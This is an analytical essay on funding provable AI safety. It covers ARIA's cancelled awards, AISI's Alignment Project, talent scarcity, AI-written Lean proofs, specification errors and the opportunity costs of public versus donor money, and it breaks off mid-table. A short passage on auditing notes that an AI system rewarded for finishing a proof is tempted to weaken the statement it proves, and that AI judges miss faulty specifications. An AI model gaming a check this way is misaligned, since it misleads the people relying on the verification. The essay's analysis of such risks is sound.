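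Neither ARIA nor any donor appears to have disclosed who made pledges, how much they promised or where the money went afterwards. Donors who had made their pledges conditional on the award owed nothing once ARIA cancelled it. They most likely kept the money for their usual grants. If they were regular AI safety funders, the field did not gain £3.6m from the condition or lose it through the cancellation.

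If ARIA funded all five planning teams, those teams spent between one and a half and three person-years on proposals for a grant that nobody received. ARIA paid for that time, but not for the time of teams that applied without a planning grant. A donor who had set aside £3.6m would have had to keep it available until the competition ended.

### The move to cybersecurity

ARIA then changed its plans for applied projects in areas such as energy and medicine. When it opened the £18m competition, it had also published a timetable for these projects. It would choose two to four areas by July 2026, and its teams would deliver working products or real trials by the end of 2027.

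Within months of cancelling the machine-learning award, ARIA also dropped the second phase of these projects. It had hoped to show companies a safer way to offer powerful AI, in which a company would keep its most capable model behind a "gatekeeper" and give the public only products with safety guarantees rather than a general chatbot. ARIA concluded that events had disproved the plan's assumption that companies might hold back models with dangerous uses.

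The pilots already under way ran until their planned end dates, and ARIA considered extensions for a few teams that had done exceptionally well. When Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, ARIA said that the contracts, funding and objectives of its tooling teams would not change. Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser.

In May 2026 Ammann published a new thesis for the programme. The programme had originally aimed for an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. Ammann now thought this consensus was unlikely to come in time, and wanted to make society more resilient to AI instead. The programme would first apply its tools to cybersecurity.

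ARIA had also gained a new chief executive in the meantime, Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, the American programme on which the cybersecurity projects were modelled. ARIA had named a verified firewall as its leading idea for a demonstration before she took over, so her appointment doesn't explain the change of direction, though it probably made a return to power grids less likely.

ARIA abandoned the £18m award and the £8.4m second phase within about a year of announcing them. Together they were budgeted at £26.4m, about 45% of the programme's £59m. The £18m stayed in the programme and cybersecurity projects replaced the second phase, so a donor who cared about the field as a whole lost little. But if a donor had paid a hospital to prepare for the second phase, the hospital would have had nothing to apply for.

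The changes also make it hard to credit ARIA with attracting private money. The £18m award was the only part of the programme known to require outside funding, and ARIA cancelled it. The cybersecurity projects might do better, since Ammann allows them to keep some of their work proprietary and hopes that commercial use will attract investment. But such investors would be paying for products and might have no interest in the safety of AI systems.

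### The Alignment Project

AISI has raised money from other funders. It launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025, with £15m for research on how to make AI systems act as people intend. By February 2026 the total had reached £27m, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI supplied £5.6m of the extra £12m, and the rest came from Microsoft, the Australian government and several smaller funders.

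AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding, which was about one in 13 of all applications and nearly 60% of the shortlist. The average grant was about £450,000.

In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI states that its money increases the number of already-vetted projects the fund can support in the current round, but does not create a new programme or influence the selection.

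The numbers make this plausible. At £450,000 each, the original £15m would have paid for about 33 projects, and OpenAI's £5.6m for about 12 more. AISI had shortlisted 101 proposals, so it did not have to search for extra projects when the money arrived. The fund was already running, so AISI needed no new staff or reviewers to handle the gift.

If AISI funded the best proposals first, OpenAI's money paid for the lower-ranked proposals among the 60, though these passed the same review as the rest.

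The claim also assumes that nobody else would have filled the gap. If AISI would have found another £5.6m in its own budget for these projects, OpenAI's gift saved the British government money. AISI's published totals don't show how much it contributed itself, or whether that amount changed as partners joined. They also don't separate cash from the computing credits some grantees receive.

The coalition has 16 members, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and they would probably have used the money in different ways otherwise. The last column of the table is an informed guess at what each would have done, because the funders have not said.

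| Kind of funder | Members | Likely alternative use |
|---|---|---|
| British public bodies | AISI, ARIA, UK Research and Innovation | Other research, some of it on AI safety |
| Foreign public bodies and institutes | The Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, CIFAR | Research in their own countries |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | Their own businesses, including in-house safety work |
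| Charitable and investment funds | Schmidt Sciences, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy | For several of them, other AI safety projects |

The company money is the most likely to be new to independent safety research. OpenAI could have spent the $7.5m on its own alignment team, but an organisation of its size probably didn't cut that team to pay for the gift. Money from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund would almost certainly have gone to other AI safety work otherwise, because the fund exists to support such work.

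Because ARIA is a member, some of the public money moved from one British agency to another, and adding ARIA's spending to the Alignment Project's £27m may count part of it twice. The list also makes the coalition look slightly broader than it is. Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer OpenAI's grant, and it is unclear whether Renaissance gave any money of its own.

The partners who joined late added 80p for every pound in the original fund. This includes all the money they gave, even if some of it would have gone to alignment research anyway. It is therefore not directly comparable with the few pence per pound that American nonprofits added to federal research money, because those figures were statistical estimates of how much private funding changed with federal funding. If OpenAI's £5.6m was the only new money, the 80p would fall to 37p.

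### How much of it is provable safety?

Little of the Alignment Project's £27m seems to go specifically to provable safety. AISI's *Our priority research areas* describes two aims for the fund: to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try, and to design systems that don't try. Proofs could help with either aim, but AISI doesn't ask for them.

AISI chose three projects to illustrate the fund's range, and none of them promises machine-checkable guarantees. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, comes closest. It is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow and oversee the reasoning, but this means the checks are not formal proofs.

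Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could govern AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. A team at Stanford is testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. The method might make models more predictable, but it wouldn't show that any particular model is safe.

Some of the fund's other grants may be closer to provable safety. OpenAI lists computational complexity theory and cryptography among the fund's topics, and both deal with what one party can prove to another. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who advises the fund, co-wrote a paper on models that prove their own correctness, which Ammann recommends as background to ARIA's programme.

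A proper estimate would require going through all 60 projects. If a tenth of the money supports provable safety, that is £2.7m, and if a quarter does, it is about £6.8m. Even the higher figure is well below half of what ARIA spends in an average year. The Alignment Project therefore shows that a public body can attract partners for AI safety, but it is weak evidence that partners will fund work on proofs.

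### The second round

In February 2026, the UK government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that a second funding round would open that summer. AISI gave the same date, and its page for applicants still listed summer as the expected reopening time.

By August AISI had changed its plans. It said on its website that the fund was closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other grants to academics. It did not explain the change there.

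HM Treasury promised AISI an extra £120m in October, so a shortage of money is not an obvious explanation, though the announcement doesn't mention a new round of the Alignment Project. AISI may have preferred to spend on its own staff or needed time to manage 60 new grants. The partners may also have been unwilling to pay again so soon.

The change matters most to the 41 teams that were shortlisted but did not win. Suppose a donor considered supporting one of them in March and thought it had a 50% chance of winning in the summer round. In expectation, half of the gift would have displaced public money, so waiting seemed sensible. By August the team had almost no chance of a similar grant that year, so nearly all of the gift would have been additional. But the team had lost five months, and its researchers might have taken other jobs.

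### What a public promise is worth

In Britain, ARIA announced two further stages of funding, a machine-learning award and a second phase of applications, but dropped both. AISI announced a second round but postponed or abandoned it. Grants already awarded fared much better. ARIA let its pilots finish and did not change its tooling contracts, and AISI's first round grew.

Three cases are too few for a reliable failure rate, especially since ARIA dropped both of its stages for much the same reason. But they suggest that donors should rely much more on signed grants than on announced budgets. Signed grants also carry some risk, because ARIA can stop its platform projects after a year.

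Suppose a donor can pay for safety specifications that will be worth 20 units per pound if a public programme goes on to use them, but only 2 if it doesn't. The same money would do 10 units of good elsewhere. If p is the chance that the programme goes ahead, the specifications are the better choice when

20p + 2(1 − p) > 10,

which means that p must be above about 44%. A signed contract would normally meet that standard. An announcement of a future round might not, given what happened to the last three.

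A donor can sometimes avoid the risk by waiting until the agency signs, or by promising to pay when it does. ARIA's matching condition worked this way, and it protected donors when the award fell through. It protected applicants less, because they had to do most of their work before anyone had committed.

Governments can also withdraw promised funding for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. According to ITPro's *£1.3 billion in funding for AI and tech projects scrapped by government*, Britain withdrew money for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and £500m for a national scheme that gives AI researchers computing power. The government blamed billions of pounds of unfunded commitments left by its predecessors, so knowing about AI would not have helped a donor predict the cuts.

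ARIA is at least open about the uncertainty. Its cybersecurity call accepts applications at any time, but ARIA warns that it may change the deadlines, pause the call or close it early. This freedom makes ARIA hard to plan around, but it also let ARIA stop an £18m project it no longer believed in. A more predictable agency might have paid the money anyway and got less for it.

ARIA's most lasting contribution may be its software. Work on the toolkit is open source or permissively licensed by default, so people can keep using and changing the code after the programme ends. But somebody will still have to fix bugs, write documentation and keep the tools compatible with new AI models.

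ARIA originally planned for the new machine-learning organisation to maintain the platform teams' code. Under its June 2025 timetable, the teams would finish in August or September 2027 and hand the code over. ARIA then cancelled that organisation and put its £18m into the toolkit, so there will be more software to maintain and nobody assigned to maintain it. In May 2026 Ammann still had no settled plan for maintenance.

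AI companies might take on some of the work. Dalrymple expected them to train new models on the toolkit's problems, because a proof checker is much harder to fool than an ordinary software test. That would give them a reason to keep the proof checker running, but not necessarily to maintain the parts that help a hospital or grid operator write a specification.

A donor who pays for work that depends on the toolkit beyond 2027 should therefore include maintenance in the cost. Suppose a specification for hospital equipment costs £200,000 and must stay usable for four years after ARIA's money ends. If the team needs £40,000 a year to keep its part of the platform working, the total cost is £360,000.

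## Is provable safety short of money, of researchers or of neither?

In late 2026 provable safety seems shorter of skilled people than of money, especially people who can lead a programme or write a good specification. For example, a donor can pay £40,000 a year to maintain a proof tool only if someone who understands the tool is free to take the job. Proofs are quickly getting cheaper, because companies are paying for AI systems that write them.

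### What money does when researchers are scarce

Suppose a field spends £5m a year on 50 researchers who cost £100,000 each, and a government then adds £5m a year. If another 50 qualified people would work at that price, the field can grow to 100 researchers. If there is nobody else to hire, funders will bid against each other until the same 50 people cost £200,000 each, and the field will get little or no extra research.

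Most fields lie between these extremes. The elasticity of supply, ε, is the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when pay rises by 1%. If ε is constant and the whole budget is spent on pay, doubling the budget multiplies the number of researchers by 2^(ε/(1 + ε)).

| Elasticity of supply | Researchers after the budget doubles | Cost of each | Researchers the original £5m now buys |
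|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | £200,000 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 57 | £174,000 | 29 |
| 1 | 71 | £141,000 | 35 |
| 4 | 87 | £115,000 | 44 |
| Unlimited | 100 | £100,000 | 50 |

The last column shows crowding out that would not appear in any grant database. If the original £5m came from foundations and the elasticity is 1, the foundations still give £5m, but that money pays for 35 people instead of 50. The displacement share would be zero because it counts only money that funders withdraw.

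Most research spending in the United States goes on salaries. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used wage data from the Current Population Survey, a large government household survey, and found that federal research spending significantly raised scientists' pay. The rise was greatest in occupations close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

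Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such pay rise, according to *rerouting the pork barrel*, a commentary on the study. That supports Goolsbee's explanation, since a general boom in engineering would have raised their pay too.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. On that basis, a programme that seemed to buy £1m of research bought between £670,000 and £770,000. Companies without federal money also lose, because they have to match the higher wages that federal funding leads to.

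ARIA probably has a much smaller effect on pay. The American government funded much of the country's research, whereas ARIA spends about £17m a year and its grantees can recruit from the huge market for programmers and mathematicians. The effect could still be strong among the few people who already know how to verify a large system. Universities often have fixed pay scales, so a shortage there would lead to unfilled posts or weaker hires rather than higher salaries.

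The supply of researchers also takes time to respond to funding. A student who starts a doctorate in verification because of ARIA's money will probably finish after the programme has closed.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

A funder can also recruit researchers from neighbouring fields. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated what this costs in medicine from how scientists responded when the NIH offered money for research on particular topics.

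To move a scientist's work by one standard deviation, which Myers calls "a qualitatively small difference", a funder had to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1m a year. These figures come from the abstract of Myers's 2018 working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). They imply raising an offer from about $330,000 to about $1.33m a year.

Myers also estimated how much research the grants produced. NIH reviewers judge an application alongside others on the same science, but it competes for money with others on the same disease. Myers used these groupings to estimate what would have happened without a grant. The published article suggests that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

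ARIA's experience looks very different. At Myers's price of $1m per scientist (about £745,000 at the October 2026 exchange rate), the £3.5m that ARIA budgeted for the first year of mathematical theory would have moved fewer than five scientists. ARIA funded 22 teams, at an average of no more than about £160,000 each if it kept to the budget.

Mathematicians may be cheaper to move to a new topic because they have no laboratories to re-equip and fewer funders to choose from. Alternatively, many of the 22 teams may have hardly changed direction, because ARIA was asking for mathematics close to what they already did. In that case, ARIA paid for more hours on familiar problems and did less to bring new people into AI safety. Comparing the teams' publications from before and after the grants would help show which explanation is right.

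### How scarce are the people?

Miyazono (2025) writes in *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following* that specialists in formal verification are in short supply, although AI could soon make up for some of the shortage. There seems to be no reliable count of them. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) gathered answers from 130 prominent experts, including three Turing Award winners. That number gives a rough idea of how few senior specialists there are, but it leaves out students and most working engineers.

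Would-be donors have already run into the shortage. Several philanthropic organisations had asked one researcher how to spend money on formal verification quickly. In the essay *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, the researcher warns that "hiring leadership for this mission will be hard", and even harder to do quickly.

The essay considers candidates by seniority. The most eminent would be nearly impossible to recruit at short notice, and many are sceptical about AI. Successful mid-career professors would be the best choice, but they can't easily leave their universities. New professors would risk not getting tenure. Doctoral students are easier to hire but lack experience and connections.

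The essay therefore recommends spending on training, including an international fellowship, a summer school for researchers and an online bootcamp of two to three months for software engineers. Its author helped create a fellowship of this kind and so isn't a neutral judge. Adam Chlipala, whom the essay names as a possible leader, replied that ordinary university groups train people better. He would bet that single American research groups currently produce more well-trained people than all the AI safety fellowships put together, and he sees an opportunity for donors because American university funding has become unreliable.

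If Chlipala is right, money is short in at least one place, and providing more there would also relieve the shortage of people. AISI's Alignment Project turned down 41 shortlisted applications, which also suggests a shortage of money, although few of these may have involved proofs.

These accounts are consistent if the field has many people who can carry out a project but few who can design and run a programme. A donor with £50,000 could then find a good researcher to support fairly easily, while a foundation that wants to spend £50m would first have to find someone to direct the work.

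Some funders may also hold back because they doubt the research is worth paying for. In *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI safety, respondents disagreed most about "building verifiable and robust AI architectures". The variance of their ratings was 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability, compared with 0.44 and 0.46 for methods of evaluating AI, which makes the standard deviations about two and a half times as large.

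The *Expert Survey* covered 105 research areas and 53 experts, but only 12 of the experts rated this area, and an architecture can be "robust" without a proof. Still, a foundation that consulted two of those 12 could easily have received opposite advice. More money for AI safety in general would not settle that disagreement.

### The 2026 inflow model

Even so, money could soon arrive much faster than researchers. In July 2026 a forum user published *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026), which models how much new wealth might reach AI safety by 2035. The model starts with the assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, then estimates how much they can sell, how much they will pay out each year and what share will go to AI safety, strictly defined. It compares the result with the amount the field could use well, given the supply of talent.

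| Year | Money available | Amount the field could use well |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $0.41bn | Not stated |
| 2028 | $6.84bn | $0.92bn |
| 2033 | About $6.8bn | All of it, for the first time |
| 2035 | About $6.8bn | $14.86bn |

Between 2028 and 2032, funders would have to delay about $20bn, release it in stages or spend it on expanding the field. If this estimate is roughly right, and provable safety received only 1.4% of the money available in 2028, it would get about $96m a year, more than four times ARIA's yearly average.

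PierreChuzeville calls this a scenario rather than a forecast, and some of its numbers already look wrong. It puts total funding in 2025 at $220m, but Coefficient alone published about $400m of AI safety grants for that year. Its figure for 2027 is well below the $1bn to $2bn that philanthropists were on course to give in 2026. A stricter definition of AI safety may explain part of the gap. But if the field is already receiving more than $920m, either funders are wasting some of it or the model underestimates the field's capacity.

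The flow of money is uncertain too. In the model, the OpenAI Foundation provides $3.17bn a year, or about 1.4% of its $221.5bn in assets. That is about seven times the rate that outsiders expected for 2026.

In the model, Anthropic's founders supply the other $3.68bn from 2028, although they will probably be free to sell shares in 2027. The model has only two sources of funding, and a fall in the value of AI companies would reduce both at once.

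The assumption about talent matters most for provable safety. The estimated amount the field could use well grows from $0.92bn to $14.86bn in seven years, or by nearly 50% a year. Hiring could hardly keep pace if most new researchers needed a doctorate first. But funders can now get proofs by paying for computing time. The field may be able to absorb almost unlimited money for proof search while having very few people to write specifications, and a single estimate of its overall capacity can't show that difference.

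### What companies are paying for anyway

AI systems that write proofs would almost certainly exist even if ARIA and the philanthropists had never funded provable safety, because AI companies have their own reasons to build them. Gavran (2026) explains the commercial reason in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*. Once AI can write programs very fast, the remaining gains come from making sure the programs are correct.

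A company can quickly overtake other people's work, as has happened in mathematics. In 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began a multi-year community effort to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude finished the first complete one in September 2026, after 11 days of largely autonomous work. Claude wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. A donor who had paid for several more years of human work on the proof would have added very little to it, though the project may also have trained people.

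A result more relevant to safety came the following month. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a joint project with Theorem, a verification start-up, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

Other companies are doing similar work. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that the number of verification start-ups has soared. One of them, Harmonic, now verifies C programs and hardware designs as well as mathematics. A gift towards a general-purpose proof-writing system would therefore add very little in late 2026. ARIA reached a similar conclusion about machine-learning skills that it expected companies to develop "by default".

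Cheaper proofs reduce only part of the cost of a verified system. Suppose the specification and world model account for 30% of the cost and the proof for 70%. If AI makes proofs ten times cheaper, the total falls to 37% of its old level, and the specification and world model make up about four-fifths of what remains. Even if proofs were free, the total would still be 30% of its old level.

### Deciding what to prove

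In *Specifications Don't Exist*, Mike Dodds of Galois, an American company that does verification work, explains the difference with a joke about aliens. The aliens will spare humanity if it gives them a formally verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year. Dodds thinks this would be absurdly expensive but possible, because researchers have verified a compiler before. If the aliens asked for a verified web browser instead, humanity would be doomed, because nobody can say precisely what a browser is supposed to do.

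Dodds wrote this in June 2025, and AI has since made the compiler problem much cheaper to solve. The achievements of 2026 fit the distinction well. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state. For the 123 libraries, the property to prove was that a program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the proofs start from 239 existing tests and cover inputs under 64 MB on a modelled computer. The proofs do not show that a library does what its users want.

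AI systems are much worse at writing specifications than at satisfying them. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) collect several examples in *The proof is in the spec*. When researchers asked Claude to model a particular piece of software, it returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to the real code. Across leading AI systems, such models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the actual program.

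In another example, the researchers gave an AI system the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45. The system translated the claim into Lean and specified that x was a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In a separate study, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning.

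Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they benefit if customers believe that specifications need experts. But the results they cite come from other researchers, who measured the problem directly.

Chlipala doubts that specifications will hold the field back for long. It would be very hard to recover the forgotten requirements of a nuclear plant's old control program, but Chlipala expects AI to redesign the whole plant around a simpler goal, such as producing electricity safely. Another commenter on the same essay points out that a secure sandbox needs only one rule, that no program inside may write to a file outside.

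This works well for new systems with clear boundaries, but hospitals and grid operators will keep much of their old equipment for years. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* says that the requirements for such software often survive only in old emails and bug reports, and that even its operators may not know everything it does. A donor can pay someone to interview these operators. The 60.5% figure could improve quickly, so a grant for this work should go mainly towards finding out what people need rather than translating their answers into Lean.

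### World models and auditing

Companies have shown less interest in proofs about the physical world. The verification successes of 2026 concern theorems, programs and chip designs, which already exist in a precise form. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs about physical systems such as drones would be so valuable that their absence suggests they aren't practical.

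That argument was stronger when every proof was expensive, since the cost might have put companies off. Proofs are now cheaper, so the next few years will be a better test. If companies still don't sell proofs about drones by 2028, it will probably be because nobody can build good enough models of wind, sensors and people. In that case, philanthropic money might fail too, even though the lack of commercial interest shows that it would be additional.

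The case for paying auditors is stronger. A company that sells verified software has little reason to look for weaknesses in its own specification, and an AI system rewarded for finishing a proof has an incentive to make the statement easier to prove. Having another AI system check the specification is not enough yet. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

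Auditors also need to examine the verification tools. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* reports that a search of several popular tools with an AI model found confirmed soundness bugs in all but one, including in Rocq, a well-established proof checker. Such bugs can let a tool accept a false claim. Bounties for finding them would cost little compared with the programmes that depend on these tools.

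Some people in the industry want the state to pay for part of this checking. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) calls for public, standardised tests with formal reasoning built in, because the ability to check AI systems is growing more slowly than the systems' capabilities. Taylor, who runs an AI company and set up the American government's centre for AI standards, knows the subject well but may gain from such a policy.

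### Public infrastructure

Economic theory predicts that companies will spend too little on verifying software that everyone shares. Suppose a proof for an open-source library costs £1m and would save each of a million firms £5. The proof would save £5m in total, but no single firm will pay for it. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* adds that the risk from a superintelligent AI could justify protecting a power grid far beyond what would be cost-effective against ordinary threats.

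Nonprofits have paid for some of this work. A centre at RAND, an American research institute, is linked to an attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, a program in the Linux kernel that encrypts internet traffic. According to Galois' *High Voltage*, the attempt will produce either a proof or a detailed account of where current tools fall short. The Beneficial AI Foundation is backing Signal Shot, which aims to verify a major application end to end.

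But the 123 libraries Anthropic verified are public infrastructure too, and it did the work without a donor. It gained publicity and a demonstration of what Claude can do, benefits the simple theory leaves out. A donor therefore can't assume that all shared software is neglected. Well-known libraries with existing tests make good demonstrations, but a small hospital's control software doesn't, so companies have less reason to verify it.

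A company can also end a demonstration once it has shown what it set out to show. The proofs cover particular compiled code, so when a library's developers release a new version, somebody has to prove the changed parts again. AI could do most of this work for the price of computing time, but a person still has to notice when a new feature needs a new specification. A donor could pay a few engineers to keep the proofs up to date for dozens of libraries.

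## Do public and philanthropic money have different opportunity costs?

Public and philanthropic money usually have different opportunity costs because they would otherwise pay for different things. If an engineer keeps a library's proofs up to date, the library's users get the same protection whether ARIA or a foundation pays the salary. But ARIA might otherwise have spent the money on research unrelated to AI, while the foundation might have funded a team that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. In that case, the opportunity cost for AI safety is higher when the foundation pays.

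### What each pound would otherwise do

The opportunity cost of public money depends on which decision is still open. Within *Safeguarded AI*, money spent on one proof can't be spent on another. By May 2026 Ammann had money left only for applications, so funding a verified firewall left less for verified medical devices. If ARIA shrank the programme, it could spend the money on other research, such as its small grants for proving where a component came from. If ministers had given ARIA less, they could have spent more on hospitals, cut taxes or borrowed less.

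For a donor who cares mainly about AI safety, moving money from one good verification project to another gains little compared with what could be gained by moving it from the general budget to verification, although the latter is much harder to do.

Donors' alternatives differ too. A fund devoted to AI safety that didn't support provable safety would fund another safety project, but Good Ventures also pays for global health. In July 2026 it raised its support for GiveWell's recommendations that year from $175m to $1bn, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). It is unclear which causes Anthropic's newly rich employees will favour, and the Associated Press reports that charities in areas from global health to animal welfare hope to win their support. If an employee would otherwise spend the money on personal purchases,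 a gift to provable safety takes no money from other AI safety work.

### How the Treasury appraises spending

The UK government's *Green Book* tells officials to value resources at their opportunity cost and to separate additionality from "deadweight", meaning outcomes that would have happened anyway. Suppose a public programme pays £100,000 each for proofs of 20 open-source libraries, and AI companies would have verified 12 of them as demonstrations. Those 12 are deadweight, so the programme's £2m has added only eight proofs, at £250,000 each.

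The *Green Book* uses "displacement" more narrowly than charities do, to mean the extent to which a gain in one place comes at the expense of places nearby, as when a subsidy draws firms from the next town. If a grant lets one university hire a verification team from its neighbour, the neighbour's loss largely offsets the gain.

Officials must also explain why businesses, households and charities can't achieve the aim without the state. A foundation that offers to pay for provable safety therefore weakens the official case for a public programme, and could crowd out public money before either has spent anything.

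The UK government and donors differ most in whose benefits they count. Except for foreign aid, the government appraises spending by its value to UK residents, who make up less than 1% of the world's population. If a proof tool protected everyone equally, the government would count less than 1% of the benefit. The UK's actual share is probably higher because rich countries use more software, but a donor who counts everyone would still value the tool far more than the government would.

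Official appraisal doesn't show whether £10m would do more good in AI safety or in hospitals. Officials may use benefit-cost ratios to compare ways of meeting the same objective, but not to compare proposals with different objectives. They also don't have to justify a whole programme when they appraise a project within it. In the *Green Book*'s railway example, the people choosing a signalling system need not show that the town needs trains. Similarly, an official choosing between two proof checkers need not show that Britain needs provable safety. A donor who wants to know the value of the state's next best use of the money has to estimate it.

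Taxes have a cost beyond the money they raise. Suppose a customer would pay a plumber £50 for an extra hour's work, and the plumber would do it for £40. A 30% tax leaves the plumber only £35, so the work doesn't happen. The Treasury collects nothing, and the two people lose £10 of value between them. Economists call this a deadweight loss, which is different from the *Green Book*'s deadweight. If such losses come to 20p for each extra pound of tax, a £10m tax-funded programme costs £12m in total.

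The UK government tells officials that they should generally leave out this cost and interest on public debt, because most proposals draw on budgets ministers have already set. That makes sense for ARIA's £59m, since choosing one verification project over another doesn't change anyone's tax bill. It makes less sense for a donor campaigning for a new programme, because the government may have to raise taxes to pay for it.

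ARIA requires that a result be unlikely without its intervention. This tests for additionality but not opportunity cost, since many bad ideas would also pass. Ammann also wants programmes to change what people think is possible or valuable, and to have the potential for massive social and economic returns.

The condition about returns helps exclude bad ideas, but it counts benefits that a safety donor may hardly value. Ammann looks for applications that could eventually be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and a project might meet that standard mainly by making electricity cheaper. ARIA and the donor could then agree on every fact about the project and still disagree about whether it was the best use of £1m.

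### GiveWell's price for displaced government money

GiveWell is unusual in estimating the value of what governments do with the money that a grant frees. In 2018 it treated such money as about 75% as cost-effective as giving cash to poor people. Its later figures, which are higher for most health grants, use a unit roughly equal to the value of doubling one poor person's consumption for a year. Preventing a young child's death from malaria counts as 116 units.

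| Use of the money | Units of good per dollar | Compared with cash |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers, as GiveWell then valued them | 0.0034 | 1 |
| Government money displaced by deworming grants | 0.0035 | 1 |
| Government money displaced by malaria, vitamin A and vaccination grants | 0.0051 | 1.5 |
| Displaced money from Gavi, an international vaccine funder | 0.0070 | 2 |
| Displaced money from the Global Fund | 0.015 | 4.5 |

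GiveWell bases these figures on guesses about where the money would go. If a malaria grant displaces government money, GiveWell assumes that 80% of that government money would go to other health spending, 10% to education and 10% to social security. Within health, it assumes that 45% would go to programmes for children under five, which save a life for about $12,300, and the rest to programmes for people aged five or over, which save a life for $30,000. On these assumptions, a dollar of health spending is worth 0.0056 units, about twice as much as a dollar spent on education or social security.

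By May 2026 GiveWell was funding programmes that did at least six times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, which is close to its earlier estimate of the value of cash transfers. Its last dollar therefore did about four times as much good as a government dollar displaced by a malaria grant. In 2024, when the general funding bar was ten times cash, the ratio was nearly seven. As philanthropists get more money and fund programmes that do less good per dollar, the gap between their opportunity cost and the government's narrows.

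GiveWell originally valued the government money displaced by deworming grants at 0.0035 units, but that figure is less certain than its four decimal places suggest because it depends heavily on one guess. GiveWell assumed that a dollar of government spending on primary schools did as much good as a dollar given through GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash. GiveWell (2026) now estimates that GiveDirectly's main programme does three to four times as much good as it had thought. If the comparisons between public services and cash still held, the figure would rise to between 0.008 and 0.010, because GiveWell expects most of the displaced money to go to schools. GiveWell might decide instead that schools do less good than cash.

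The chance of displacement is also hard to estimate. For malaria medicine in Burkina Faso, GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) reduces the estimated value of a grant by 43% to account for other funders. GiveWell's staff thought a reduction of 23% to 64% was plausible.

Public money displaced by a grant sometimes does as much good elsewhere as the grant does. After America cut its foreign aid, GiveWell made grants for malaria prevention in six African countries. GiveWell's *Short-Term SMC Campaign Gaps* (2025) acknowledges that these grants might crowd out spending by the countries' own governments. GiveWell expected those governments to prioritize other gaps, such as malaria treatment, and had no strong view on which use was better. If the money does as much good in treatment as in prevention, the crowding out does no harm.

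A donor can apply this method to ARIA, though nobody can count the lives that a proof saves. Suppose verification is worth 6 units per pound, ARIA's other research 1 and general public spending 0.5. If ARIA dropped a project, the donor might expect 60% of the money to stay in verification, 30% to go to other research and 10% to return to the Treasury. The money would then be worth about 4 units per pound on average, because most of it would stay in verification.

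### A project that the state should fund and the donor should not

Suppose instead that the state's money comes from the general budget, where it would otherwise do only 1 unit of good per pound. A verification project does 6 units per pound, and the donor's best alternative does 10. The state and the donor each have one pound to spend.

| Who pays for the project | Good done by the donor's pound | Good done by the state's pound | Total |
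|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| The donor | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| The state | 10 | 6 | 16 |

The total falls by 4 if the donor pays and rises by 5 if the state pays, so a donor can turn down a project and still hope that the government funds it.

The donor might do better still by helping the government to fund it. Suppose a £100,000 gift pays for a pilot that raises the chance of a £10m public programme from 30% to 40%. On average, the gift redirects £1m of public money, and each of those pounds does 5 more units of good than before. The net gain is 5 million units, compared with 1 million from spending the £100,000 on the donor's best alternative.

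In general, the gift yields

Δp × S × (m − s),

where Δp is the rise in the programme's chance, S is its size, m is the value of a pound spent on the project and s is the value of a pound in the state's alternative use. The *Green Book* asks officials to calculate "switching values", the points at which changing an assumption makes an option stop being worthwhile. The last column of the table gives the equivalent for this gift, the value at which it would do only as much good as the donor's alternative.

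| Assumption changed | From | To | Net gain from the gift | Switching value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
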